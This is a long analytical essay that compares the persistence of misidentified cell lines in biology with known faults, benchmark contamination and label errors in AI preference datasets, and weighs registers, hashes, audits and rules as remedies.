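The count of 32,755 articles could include some wrongly and miss others. In random samples, 6.5% of the hits were false, in some cases because the authors had reported what the cells really were. But many articles name their cell lines only in the methods section, which the search didn't cover. For this reason, Souren, Fusenig and colleagues (2022), in *Cell line authentication*, think the count is "only the tip of the iceberg".

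Some of the articles still have value. A study of basic chemistry that HeLa shares with most human cells may be sound even if the cells were mislabeled, as Gartler himself noted in 1968. But a study of how a virus enters intestinal cells isn't sound if the cells came from a cervix. A citation may also concern a part of an article that doesn't depend on the tissue.

Souren and colleagues also cite Christopher Korch and Amanda Capes-Davis, who estimate that researchers spent roughly $990 million to produce 9,894 articles using just two false lines, HEp-2 and Intestine 407. That is almost exactly $100,000 per article, so they probably assumed a flat cost for each. The total is best read as the cost of the research, an unknown part of which was wasted.

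HEp-2 was one of the lines that Gartler showed to be misidentified. Another study they cite found 1,036 articles up to January 2018 that described HEp-2 as laryngeal cancer, and the number of such articles had grown over three decades. More than 50 years after Gartler's paper, the *International Journal of Cancer* was still receiving manuscripts with the same mistake.

### The register

In 2010 Capes-Davis, Ian Freshney and colleagues published a table of 360 false lines, a successor to Nelson-Rees's lists. The International Cell Line Authentication Committee (ICLAC), a group of volunteers, has maintained the table since 2012. Its members review the test results and the origin of the samples before they add a line, and they can vote on each change. The table had 576 entries by June 2021, and the 15 February version of ICLAC's *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines* (2026) has 608. No genuine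 cells are known to exist for 560 of them, and HeLa is the contaminant in 145.

This care makes the register reliable but slow. ICLAC's *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines Version 14 Release Notes* (2026) list 15 lines without genuine stock that were added in the 22 months since the previous version. Two more lines went onto an internal list of cases that need more data.

The register has had little visible effect on which cell lines laboratories use. Horbach and Halffman found that the yearly number of articles using misidentified lines was still growing, although lists of these lines had been public since the 1970s. Cell research as a whole was growing too, so the share may not have risen. Their three case studies suggest that the problem persists because scientists don't look up lines they already have. These articles rarely carry a warning, because journals seldom retract or correct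 articles over a cell line. Horbach and Halffman propose adding a short notice to each article that gives the true identity of the cells, so that readers can judge the consequences themselves.

The risk of contamination also depends on where a laboratory gets its cells. The German cell bank DSMZ checked 848 leukaemia and lymphoma lines that it received between 1990 and 2014. Contamination fell from 15% to 6% among lines that came from their makers or from certified banks, but stayed between 14% and 18% among those that had passed through another laboratory. However, Souren and colleagues found several banks in China that sold HeLa as stomach or liver cancer, sometimes with misleading certificates.

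### Identifiers and funders' rules

A research resource identifier (RRID) is a permanent code for one particular material, such as CVCL_0030 for the HeLa cell line. The code prevents confusion between lines with similar names. It may also alert authors to lines with known problems, because they have to look up the code in Cellosaurus or on the RRID website, and both flag such lines.

Papers that give RRIDs contain fewer problem lines, according to a 2019 study that Souren and colleagues cite. But this is a correlation. Authors who look up a code may already be more careful, so requiring codes from everyone could have a smaller effect.

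Menke, Roelandse and colleagues (2020), in *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric*, used software to check whether the methods sections of nearly 1.6 million open-access articles identified the exact materials used. Either a Research Resource Identifier (RRID) or a supplier's catalogue number was enough. The share of cell lines that could be identified rose only from 36.8% in 1997 to 39.3% in 2019, while the share of antibodies rose from 11.6% to 43.3%.

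The antibody figures show how much depends on enforcement. Between 2014 and 2019, the share of identifiable antibodies rose from 11% to 97% in *Cell*, which had introduced a standard table of materials, and from 27% to 90% in *eLife*, which had adopted RRIDs. In *PLOS ONE* it rose only from 23% to 32%. Menke and colleagues note that authors mostly ignored requests for RRIDs in a journal's general instructions or a checklist, but supplied them when an editor asked directly. A paper can clearly identify a cell line and still have used the wrong cells, so these figures only measure improvements in record-keeping.

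Nardone argued in his white paper that education and warnings were not enough. He wanted funders to make authentication a condition of grants and journals to make it a condition of publication. According to Souren and colleagues, funders that now require proof of authentication from applicants include the US National Institutes of Health, Cancer Research UK and Germany's Wilhelm Sander Foundation. This seems sensible, since the test then comes before the money is spent, but Souren and colleagues give no figures on whether the rules have reduced the use of false lines.

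### Compulsory testing at one journal

The *International Journal of Cancer* has the strictest authentication requirement with published results. After Nardone's appeal, its editors tried to form a group of leading journals and funders that would all require authentication. The others declined, saying that authors and reviewers were responsible, and the journal introduced the requirement on its own in 2010. For every human cell line, authors must supply a recent test report or an invoice from a trusted cell bank. A qualified staff member checks these documents before peer review.

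Souren and colleagues, several of whom work for the journal, analysed 747 manuscripts from July 2018 to June 2021. About 65% were submitted without valid documents, at least eight years after the rule began. The manuscripts used 4,138 human lines, counting each line once per manuscript, and the staff found that 216 of them (5.2%) were misidentified. The true figure is probably higher, because authors never produced valid documents for about a quarter of the lines. HeLa accounted for 44% of the cases.

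The check works as a filter. Authors had to remove false lines from their manuscripts, and the journal rejected 35 manuscripts for severe problems. Six of those included obviously forged documents, such as altered test charts or invoices for lines that the named supplier doesn't sell.

It may not keep false results out of the literature. Souren and colleagues followed 63 manuscripts that the journal had rejected and in which they had noticed serious cell line problems. The authors had all already received an explanation of what was wrong.

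| What happened next | Manuscripts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published in another journal | 50 | 79% |
| Published with the false lines' data still included | 45 | 71% |
| Published with data from a line that has no known genuine stock | 32 | 51% |
| Published with such a line's data under another line's name | 5 | 8% |

Each row after the first includes some manuscripts already counted. For the 32 in the third row, the authors can't have fixed the problem by obtaining better cells, because none are known to exist. The five renamed cases are worse than the original error, because readers can no longer find them by looking up the line. *Nature*, *Cell Press* and others have adopted their own, less strict authentication policies, and *PLOS ONE* recommends testing but doesn't always require it.

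The figures also don't show whether the rule made laboratories more careful, because the journal has no comparable rate from before 2010. Ralston and Haskayne see signs of improvement, since authors failed to resubmit 1,400 manuscripts after the journal asked for authentication in 2011–2013, while the later analysis found 216 misidentified lines. But this comparison shows very little, because it sets manuscripts with missing paperwork against misidentified lines.

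### Mix-ups that no register lists

The newest rates come from NorthGene. Ralston and Haskayne report on 1,328 continuous human lines that customers sent in for authentication in 2024 and 2025:

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| Inconclusive | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| Inconclusive and confirmed as a mixture | 1.8% | 1.6% |

The percentages correspond to about 39 misidentified lines out of 830 in the first year and 12 out of 500 in the second. Chance alone would rarely produce such a drop, but a change in the customers easily could, and two years of data are too few to show a trend.

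The rates also do not describe laboratories in general. Most of the samples came from western Europe, and all came from people who pay for testing, who are probably more careful than average. That would make the rates too low. But some customers may have sent a line because they already suspected it was misidentified, which would make the rates too high. Ralston and Haskayne acknowledge both problems. They also work for companies with an interest in selling the test, though that is no reason to doubt the counts.

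None of the misidentified or contaminated lines was on the ICLAC register. Ralston and Haskayne conclude that the mix-ups probably happened in the customers' laboratories and were not inherited from a well-known false line. This is likely, but the way the test works may also help explain why no registered lines were found. Someone who sends in HEp-2 will usually get a match, because the reference profile for HEp-2 is HeLa's. A service that compares the sample with its expected profile, but doesn't look up the name in the register, would report the line as authentic.

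At the *International Journal of Cancer*, by contrast, 126 of the 216 misidentified lines (58%) were known false lines with no genuine stock, which an editor could have caught by looking up their names. Most of the other 90 had names with no warning attached, so only testing the cells could have identified them.

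## Testing whether a preference dataset is what it is said to be

STR profiling can identify a cell line because its cells all carry the donor's DNA. The text of a preference pair has no comparable marker of who judged it or which dataset it came from. But text can be copied exactly, and checking that two copies are identical takes almost no effort. Authenticating preference data involves four separate questions, and a dataset can pass the test for one and fail the test for another.

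| Question | Test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the stated version? | Compare hashes | Faults in the original version pass |
| Does it overlap a benchmark? | Search for shared text | Reworded questions pass |
| Are the labels right? | Have another judge decide again | Errors common to both judges pass |
| Did a given model train on it? | Probe the model's behaviour | Other causes can look the same |

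### Hashes for files and for pairs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 64-character code. Swapping the two answers in a single pair changes the code completely. If a dataset's makers publish the code, anyone can compute it for a downloaded copy and compare the two.

Comparing hashes of whole files is often too strict a test, because saving the same pairs in another order or format also changes the hash. Hashing each pair separately avoids this problem and shows which pairs differ between two versions.

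*Skywork-Reward-V2* removed duplicates from 40 million pairs by hashing the conversation, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together. Two copies of a pair with opposite labels get different hashes under this method, so both stay in the data. A second hash that ignores the order of the answers would find these contradictions.

Hashes would also clear up confusion over names. Djuhera and colleagues write "HelpSteer" when they mean HelpSteer2, while the training mixture in *RLHF Workflow* includes the original HelpSteer. Someone comparing only the names would think both teams had used the same data.

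A matching hash proves only that a copy is faithful to the original. A copy of UltraFeedback with the false scores of 10 still matches the expected hash, just as a sample of the cell line HEp-2 matches a reference profile that is really HeLa's.

### How paraphrase defeats text matching

The script that found the Skywork overlap searched for runs of 7 to 13 shared words. Longer runs give fewer false alarms but are easier to break. In a 40-word test question, replacing the 13th, 26th and 39th words leaves no run of 13 intact, so three changes hide the question from a 13-word search. It takes five changes to hide it from a 7-word search and eight to hide it from a 5-word search. A language model asked to paraphrase the question will usually change more words than that.

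*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a two-round search for benchmark contamination in its training pairs. The first round looked for pairs that shared 13 consecutive words with a prompt from any of the team's benchmarks, and about 23% of the pairs it flagged were false alarms. The second looked for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in the answers as well as the prompts, and a language model then filtered out matches that were only common phrases. None of the new matches was real contamination.

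This is good evidence against copied text but weaker evidence against paraphrase, because the language model checked only pairs that the word search had already found. Catching a thorough paraphrase would require comparing every training prompt with the test questions by meaning, and deciding when two questions on the same topic are similar enough to count as the same question.

### Random samples and sorted ones

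Auditors can rarely go back to the original judge, so they measure how often the dataset's labels disagree with another judge's. Only part of that disagreement is error. Auditors also have to decide which pairs to examine.

If a fraction f of the pairs is faulty, a random sample of n pairs contains no faulty ones with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% of the pairs are faulty, a random sample of 200 has about a 13% chance of containing none of them (0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.134).

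| Share of pairs with the fault | Chance that 200 random pairs include none | Pairs needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.2% | 99 |
| 1% | 13% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 2,995 |

Even when the sample includes a faulty pair, the reader may mistake it for an annotator's slip and not recognize a pattern. If a fault affects 1% of the dataset, a sample of 200 pairs contains two faulty pairs on average, and three or more only 32% of the time.

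About 0.8% of the scored answers in UltraFeedback had a false score of 10, so a random sample of 200 answers would have included none of them about 21% of the time. Argilla's staff found the bug by sorting the answers by score instead. If half the top-scoring answers are falsely scored, reading ten of them will reveal at least one error about 99.9% of the time.

Sorting works when a fault puts the affected pairs at one end of a scale, such as score, length, or the gap between two ratings that should agree. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) uses a similar idea to compare reward models, selecting the pairs of answers on which two models disagree most. An auditor could likewise start with the pairs where a second judge disagrees most strongly with the recorded label. An audit also needs random pairs, because the overall error rate can't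 be estimated from a sample chosen this way.

Reviewers also need time and tools. In one experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people checked preference pairs under three conditions, and the team trained a reward model on each result. When the reviewers saw only the conversation and the two answers, the model's average score rose by 0.4 points. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer required, and by 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models to check facts and code. A reviewer who quickly reads 200 pairs will therefore probably miss many labels that are wrong because of a factual error.

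### A reward model that disagreed with a quarter of the labels

Djuhera and colleagues automated the check by having a reward model, FsfairX, score both answers in every pair of five datasets: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, the Tülu 3 mixture, a collection of 44,218 pairs known as ORPO, and Code-Preference-Pairs. In the first four, FsfairX scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. It agreed more often with the labels in Code-Preference-Pairs, whose maker had planted bugs in the rejected programs and so knew which answer was better.

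The paper treats the disagreements in the other datasets as pairs in the wrong order, but some of them must be the reward model's own mistakes. Suppose a label is right with probability q, the auditor is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

An agreement rate of 75% then fits very different amounts of error:

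| Auditor's accuracy | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 85% | 14% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 95% | 22% |

According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, FsfairX gets 84.7% on RewardBench but only 63.1% on a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena. Its accuracy on the audited datasets is unknown, so the true error rate could be well below 20%. Many of the pairs are also near-ties, especially in HelpSteer2, where most score differences were close to zero.

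### An auditor trained on the data it audits

The formula assumes that the auditor and the labels err independently. Djuhera and colleagues call FsfairX independent, but their appendix lists UltraFeedback among FsfairX's training datasets. UltraFeedback made up 40% of the full training mixture described in *RLHF Workflow*, the paper they cite for the model. The Tülu 3 mixture also overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback, so at least two of the five audits were partly circular.

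A reward model trained on a dataset can still catch scattered errors in it, but is less reliable for systematic ones. In the earlier example of invented citations, the faulty reward model would accept the 74% of labels that favour the fake source and flag the 26% that are correct. Deleting the flagged pairs would leave only labels that favour the fake source in that group.

As a second check, Djuhera's team scored the Tülu 3 and ORPO pairs with a Skywork reward model and found a similar spread of score differences. But the two reward models are probably related through ArmoRM, which was built on FsfairX and labelled most of the training pairs for the 2024 Skywork models from Liu and colleagues. A similar spread also doesn't show that the two models flagged the same pairs.

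Filtering with FsfairX seemed to help a little. The cleanest test used HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels that FsfairX could not have trained on. Keeping only the pairs where FsfairX agreed with the label raised the average benchmark score by 0.7 points for one base model and 0.4 for another. (Averaging the two leaderboard scores in the same table gives 0.5 and 0.3.) Keeping only the pairs with the largest score gaps lowered the averages by about a point. The final mixture, UltraMix, beat the Tülu 3 mixture by 2.1 and 2.5 points with 30% fewer pairs, but its pairs were also selected for clear prompts and a better balance of tasks.

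### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Two use GPT-4o to rate both answers again. Six use reward models, either trained on the dataset itself or voting as a committee of six public models. The other five use rules of thumb, such as keeping only complex prompts. Most methods come in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that flips their labels.

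Yeh and Li applied each method to four datasets, trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on every result, and had a separate reward model score the trained models' answers. These are the average scores for some of the methods:

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
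| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee rejected was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. The committee needed less than six hours on four processors to process HH-RLHF, a job that would have cost about $350 with GPT-4o.

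Removing flagged pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 direct comparisons. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had rejected and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Flipping the label can't fix a poor prompt, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

Flipping labels worked better in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where adding discarded pairs with flipped labels improved the reward models at every stage. This is probably because people had verified part of the data, and a reward model trained on the verified pairs helped decide which pairs to discard.

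Only three of the 13 cleaning methods raised UltraFeedback's score, one of them by just 0.005, and none did when a different reward model graded the answers. When tested on four other base models, majority voting with removal improved the results for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF every time, but for UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 in only three of eight cases.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that a majority of the committee rejects raised the score from 6.32 to 8.48, while removing only the subset it rejects unanimously lowered the score to 3.27. This is hard to explain, and Yeh and Li don't discuss it. If it reflects variation between training runs, the smaller differences in the table mean very little.

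The graders may also not be independent of the committee. Judging by *Skywork-Reward-V2*, at least four of the six voters and the separate grader belong to a family of reward models that share Skywork's base models or training data. A policy trained on pairs that match the voters' preferences could score well with the grader just because these models are related.

GPT-4o, which is outside this family, judged the policy trained on data cleaned by majority voting at least as good as the one trained on uncleaned data in 65 to 77% of comparisons. Using an outside judge helps, but these percentages include ties. Two equally good models that tied in a third of comparisons would each score 67%.

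Yeh and Li also point out that they had no verified labels to compare with. The benchmark therefore measures whether cleaning improves a trained model, but not how many wrong labels a method finds or how many correct ones it deletes.

### Minority views that look like errors

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a short answer to a detailed one, 20% prefer the detailed one, and the dataset records all their choices correctly. A judge that has learned the majority's preference will still disagree with the 20%, and cleaning will remove or flip their labels. A reward model trained on the original labels would learn a gap of 1.39 points in favour of the short answer. After cleaning, every label favours the short answer, and training keeps widening the gap.

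Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives the same warning about its human protocol, which gave annotators detailed guidelines for each pair. Annotators worked first on objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pairs they couldn't decide. This approach is sensible for mathematics and code, but the Skywork team classed roughly a quarter of its pairs as subjective.

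A committee vote can't show whether an annotator who disagrees with it has an unpopular preference or misclicked. The annotator's other choices sometimes help to settle this, because someone who values detail will repeatedly choose detailed responses, while misclicks are unlikely to follow a pattern. This check requires an ID for each annotator, which binarized datasets usually lack.

### The JudgeBench probe

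When a developer keeps its training data closed, outsiders can only examine the model. Zhilin Wang did this with Skywork's second generation of reward models in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. The 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench end with an odd instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, as in "KKKKK". This has no bearing on which answer is correct, so Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers, and tested five models again:

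| Skywork reward model | Original score | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 8B, 40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Version 0.1, Llama 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Version 0.2, Llama 8B | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The first two models make the best comparison because they share a base model and 26 million training pairs. The 40M model also trained on pairs from a discarded pool of 14 million, with their labels flipped. It scored 5.8 points higher than the other model on the original questions and 3.2 points lower on the edited ones, so the extra pairs probably made it more dependent on JudgeBench's format.

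The probe doesn't show that the model trained on JudgeBench's questions. Zhilin Wang says the test makes this possible but not definite. Pairs from another source with a similar format could have had the same effect. The repeated letters may also make an answer easier to identify, which would explain why all five models lost points.

The sample is also small. A drop of 13.6 points is a net loss of 21 questions, compared with 7 for the sibling model. If about 30 verdicts changed in either direction for the first model and about 20 for the sibling, the two drops differ by only about two standard errors.

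Skywork's team doesn't appear to have replied to Wang directly, although its paper has since appeared at the 2026 ICLR conference as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a two-round search for shared text, which is the closest thing to an answer. JudgeBench's odd instruction is 25 words long, so the 13-word search should have removed any training prompt that repeated it exactly. If the search worked as described, the model must have become sensitive to the format in some other way, perhaps through a reworded instruction.

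### Withholding pairs to detect training

Wang's probe has no known error rate, because nobody knows how many points a model with clean training data would lose. A dataset's makers can design a test with known error rates by setting aside some pairs at random before publishing and keeping them secret. A reward model trained on the published pairs should agree with their labels slightly more often than with the labels of the secret pairs. For a model that never saw the dataset, the two agreement rates should differ only by chance. This is a form of dataset inference, which tests whether a model trained on a whole dataset rather than on one particular example.

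Suppose a model agrees with 78% of the labels it trained on and 75% of the secret ones. Agreement on a single pair is then almost no evidence that the model trained on that pair. If the chance was 50% beforehand, agreement raises it only to 51%. Many pairs together provide much more evidence.

| Published and secret pairs tested | Models wrongly accused | Guilty models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 of each | 5% | About 29% |
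| 10,000 of each | 1% | Under 1% |

The three-point difference is an assumption, and a smaller difference would require more pairs. The comparison also has to stay within one dataset, because FsfairX's agreement with the labels was between 70 and 80% both for UltraFeedback, which it had trained on, and for HelpSteer2, which it had not. It is too late to run this test on UltraFeedback, because its makers published all the pairs.

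## Registers, version records and requirements for preference data

A test can find a fault in a preference dataset, but somebody then has to tell the people who use it. Biologists tried a public register, permanent identifiers and compulsory testing, and the register on its own changed little. The case for doing the same with preference data rests on five claims:

1. Many models draw on the same preference datasets for long enough that a warning still matters when it comes.
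2. Someone can describe a fault definitely enough to put it on a list.
3. People who use a listed dataset will see the entry and act on it.
4. A requirement by hosting sites, conferences or funders changes practice where a list alone does not.
5. The effort costs less than the harm it prevents.

The third claim is the weakest, and the fourth matters mostly because of that.

### Whether the same datasets stay in use

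The developers with the most users may have little need of public preference data. They keep their own collections private, often for licensing or intellectual property reasons, according to Djuhera and colleagues. Skywork published its 80K set in 2024 but not the 40 million pairs behind its next reward models, and in July 2025 it had no plans to release them, according to *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. A laboratory can also use a current model to label new pairs. For mathematics and code, it can often do without a judge, because a program can check the final answer or run the code and use the result as the reward. A warning about UltraFeedback does not help a developer who works this way.

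It is still useful to people who build open models. UltraMix, which Djuhera's team released in November 2025, takes pairs from all five datasets the team audited, including UltraFeedback. The team also published annotated copies of the five, so each now exists in one more version.

Training with checkable rewards also reuses data, since the problems and their answers often come from shared collections. In the map by Li and colleagues, 19 datasets draw directly on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 14 on GSM8K. The number of new mathematics datasets with identifiable earlier sources rose from 18 in 2024 to 33 in 2025. A wrong entry in an answer key does the same damage as a wrong label, because training rewards the wrong answer.

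A bigger worry is that a register as slow as ICLAC's might list a preference dataset after most people had dropped it. Horbach and Halffman found that papers introducing cell lines before 1980 had gone on collecting citations for over 40 years on average, whereas HH-RLHF is only four years old. But the known faults in preference datasets came to light quickly. Argilla's staff reported the UltraFeedback bug in the year the dataset appeared, while the cell line ALVA-31 had been around for eight years before anyone exposed it. Researchers were still training on UltraFeedback in August 2026. An early warning about preference data can therefore come before most of its use, at least for open models and academic research.

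### What could go on a list

A label that one user considers a fault may match another user's preference. *Helpful or Safe?* interprets UltraFeedback's labels as one of several reasonable ways to trade helpfulness against safety. Listing the dataset as "unsafe" in a register would mean taking a side in the dispute over how to make that trade-off.

A register can avoid this by listing only mismatches between a dataset and its own description, and overlaps between the dataset and named tests. Maintainers can check an entry by asking whether two people who disagree about what makes a good answer would still agree that the entry is true.

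| Finding | Would both agree? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 10 beside critiques in which GPT-4 called the answer useless | Yes | Register |
| TruthfulQA questions among the prompts | Yes | Register |
| A stray marker in every rejected Magpie Ultra answer | Yes | Register |
| A copy that describes GPT-4's labels as human | Yes | Register, under that copy |
| Labels that favour helpfulness over safety | No | Description of the dataset |
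| Chatbot Arena votes against refusals | No | Description of the dataset |
| 6% of UltraFeedback items flagged by Cleanlab | No, since a flag doesn't prove an error | Neither, until someone reads the pairs |

A cell line from the wrong donor is entirely mislabeled, but a dataset with 3% bad pairs still mostly matches its description. A register entry should therefore flag only the affected pairs. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) includes invented sample reports that describe real flaws in SWE-bench, a test of repairing software. Under these reports, users would exclude certain withdrawn tasks from their analyses and could continue using the benchmark with caution.

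Machine learning has little experience of listing faults like these. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021) studied six image and video datasets that their makers had withdrawn or cut back for reasons including privacy, consent and offensive content. None was withdrawn or cut back because of wrong labels or leaked test questions. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reviewers had judged 1,593 of 2,832 categories of people "potentially offensive", which is the kind of judgment a register of faults should avoid. The framework includes a way to appeal, which a register would also need. The users who wrongly listed SOLAR as contaminated corrected their list only because someone happened to object.

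### Lists that already exist

The closest thing to a register is a public database from CONDA, a 2024 workshop on data contamination. Contributors name a training corpus or model, the test found in it, the percentage affected and the evidence, and others can discuss each entry before it is added. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues counted 566 entries from 23 contributors in June 2024 (*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, 2024). Their 432 findings of contamination and 144 findings of none add up to 576, so one of the figures must be slightly off.

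The database was built for pretraining data. The report's list of contaminated corpora consists mostly of web text and code, and it omits UltraFeedback and Nectar, although the TruthfulQA questions in them had been publicly known for months. The organizers promised to keep the database running and add newer models, but their published count dates from June 2024, so it can't show how well the database has been maintained since. A second tool, infini-gram-mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, depends less on volunteers because it searches large text collections itself. Anyone can submit a test. For SQuAD, a reading test, the contaminated share ranges from 1.5% to 40.1% depending on the collection. However, the system can't find faults in preference datasets by searching web text.

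Leaderboard flags have come closer. In *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, Hugging Face staff asked users to report each suspect model in its own discussion, so that a flag could link to the evidence. They couldn't test every model themselves because the test needed probabilities that the leaderboard had not saved. One user complained that there was no working search for existing reports on a model. Another asked whether the site could also flag contaminated datasets and hide the models trained on them. Nobody in the discussion took up this suggestion, though flagging datasets would have addressed the source of the contamination.

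These flags also last only as long as the site that shows them. Hugging Face retired that leaderboard in 2025. Papers with Code, which linked papers to their code and data, had a banner on its page for the image collection Tiny Images saying that the dataset had been retracted and should not be used. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) presents this banner as a good example. Papers with Code shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera, although its data remains public. ICLAC's volunteers have maintained their register since 2012, and a register of datasets would need an owner able to maintain it for a similarly long time.

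### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

In 2019 the makers of DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus, took it down after a backlash. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found at least 135 later papers that used the data, many of them at leading conferences (*Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*). *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) reports that 116 of these papers used derived datasets.

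In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), the same team then examined about a fifth of the papers citing two withdrawn datasets, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M (Microsoft's collection of face photographs), or their derivatives. Papers in that sample published in 2020 had used DukeMTMC or a derivative 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M 54 times. Scaled up to all the citing papers, those counts would be roughly 370 and 275 for the year.

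Surviving copies explain much of this. MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two archives, five derived datasets still contained its images, and 20 code repositories still offered models trained on it. Some of the rest is due to a lack of clear warnings. Microsoft said it withdrew the dataset because "the research challenge is over", and the dataset's old page held only filler text. Of the six cases that Luccioni and colleagues studied, only the makers of Tiny Images asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. The studies are therefore better evidence of what happens after a quiet withdrawal than after a clear warning.

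Scientists still cite retracted papers, even though the papers carry clear warnings. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) drew 400 retracted papers at random and looked them up in OpenAlex, a large index of research. The index had 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted, but 212 were cited in work published at least a year after the retraction. Some of these citations may be critical of the retracted paper, and others will be due to slow publishing.

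The same study looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used for training language models, and estimated that the collection held about 12,000 of them. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A correction on a separate page is lost when someone copies the text.

*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on GitHub using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found earlier. The two teams searched in different ways, so the real drop may be smaller. Still, the finding is hopeful, because withdrawing a dataset may take some years to reduce its use.

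Warnings are easier to attach to preference data than to cell lines or papers because most people get the data through software. A typical training script downloads a dataset from Hugging Face by name. The host could make that download print a warning that identifies the fault and the repaired version. This would reach people who never consult a register, whom the biologists failed to reach. Someone who downloaded a renamed copy would miss the warning unless the host recognized the copy by comparing hashes of its preference pairs.

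### The repaired versions of UltraFeedback and Skywork 80K

UltraFeedback's makers fixed the score bug. According to their dataset card, the first version had 2,628 answers with an overall score of 10, many of which should have had a 1. They changed the score to 1 for answers with very low aspect ratings, kept the 10 for those with high ratings, and had those in between rescored based on the original critique.

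The repaired UltraFeedback file has the same name as the faulty one, so if a paper gives only the dataset's name, readers can't tell which scores it used. Copies made before the repair also remain faulty. Hugging Face keeps a history of each dataset, so the faulty file is normally still available as an old revision, and researchers could use it to run the missing comparison between faulty and repaired scores.

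Skywork handled this better by releasing the repaired data as a separate dataset. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* reports that the original became "v0.1" only after version 0.2 existed. Version 0.1 stayed online with a note on its card about the overlap with RewardBench and a recommendation to use version 0.2 for anything tested on RewardBench.

The original report by natolambert is also a good model for a fault notice. It includes counts for each part of the test, examples, the script, a list of the overlapping prompts and a link to a cleaned copy. The RewardBench leaderboard then added a flag for models known to have trained on the faulty version. Hugging Face flagged models over TruthfulQA, but nobody seems to have flagged any over the UltraFeedback score bug, even though it is the clearest labelling error.

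### What hosts, conferences and laws require

In biology, researchers supplied identifiers when journals required them but mostly didn't when journals only asked. Sites that host datasets still only ask for this kind of information. Hugging Face's dataset cards have fields for the source datasets and for whether people or machines made the annotations, and its model pages have fields for training data and parent models, but uploaders can leave all of these fields blank.

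The machine learning conference NeurIPS has required machine-readable metadata for new datasets submitted to its datasets track since 2025. Under its code of ethics, authors should not use datasets that their makers have taken down, except to audit them. Neither rule would have stopped anyone from training on UltraFeedback's false scores, because the dataset was published before the metadata requirement and its makers never withdrew it.

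Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers who offer Californians a generative AI system to publish a high-level summary of its training data. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so preference data is included. The summary must give the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, the types of labels and any cleaning. Developers don't have to state who applied the labels or list known errors, and the law places no duty on someone who only publishes a dataset.

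The European Union's AI Act requires a similar summary from providers of general-purpose models, on a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers post-training, but providers have to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type that they used. For a model trained on a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 30 billion tokens, and the binarized UltraFeedback pairs come to about 30 million. Most of the small open models trained on UltraFeedback are exempt for a different reason. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and a few hours of DPO uses far less.

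The law covers preference data in principle, but it would not have exposed any of the faults in UltraFeedback or the Skywork set. A stricter rule could also push the problem elsewhere. When the *International Journal of Cancer* turned away papers over cell lines, most of the researchers published in another journal, and moving a dataset to another site takes minutes. A leaderboard has more leverage because developers want to be on it. One participant in the Hugging Face discussion proposed that developers should have to state a model's lineage before entering it, and a staff member called adding lineage to model pages a great idea.

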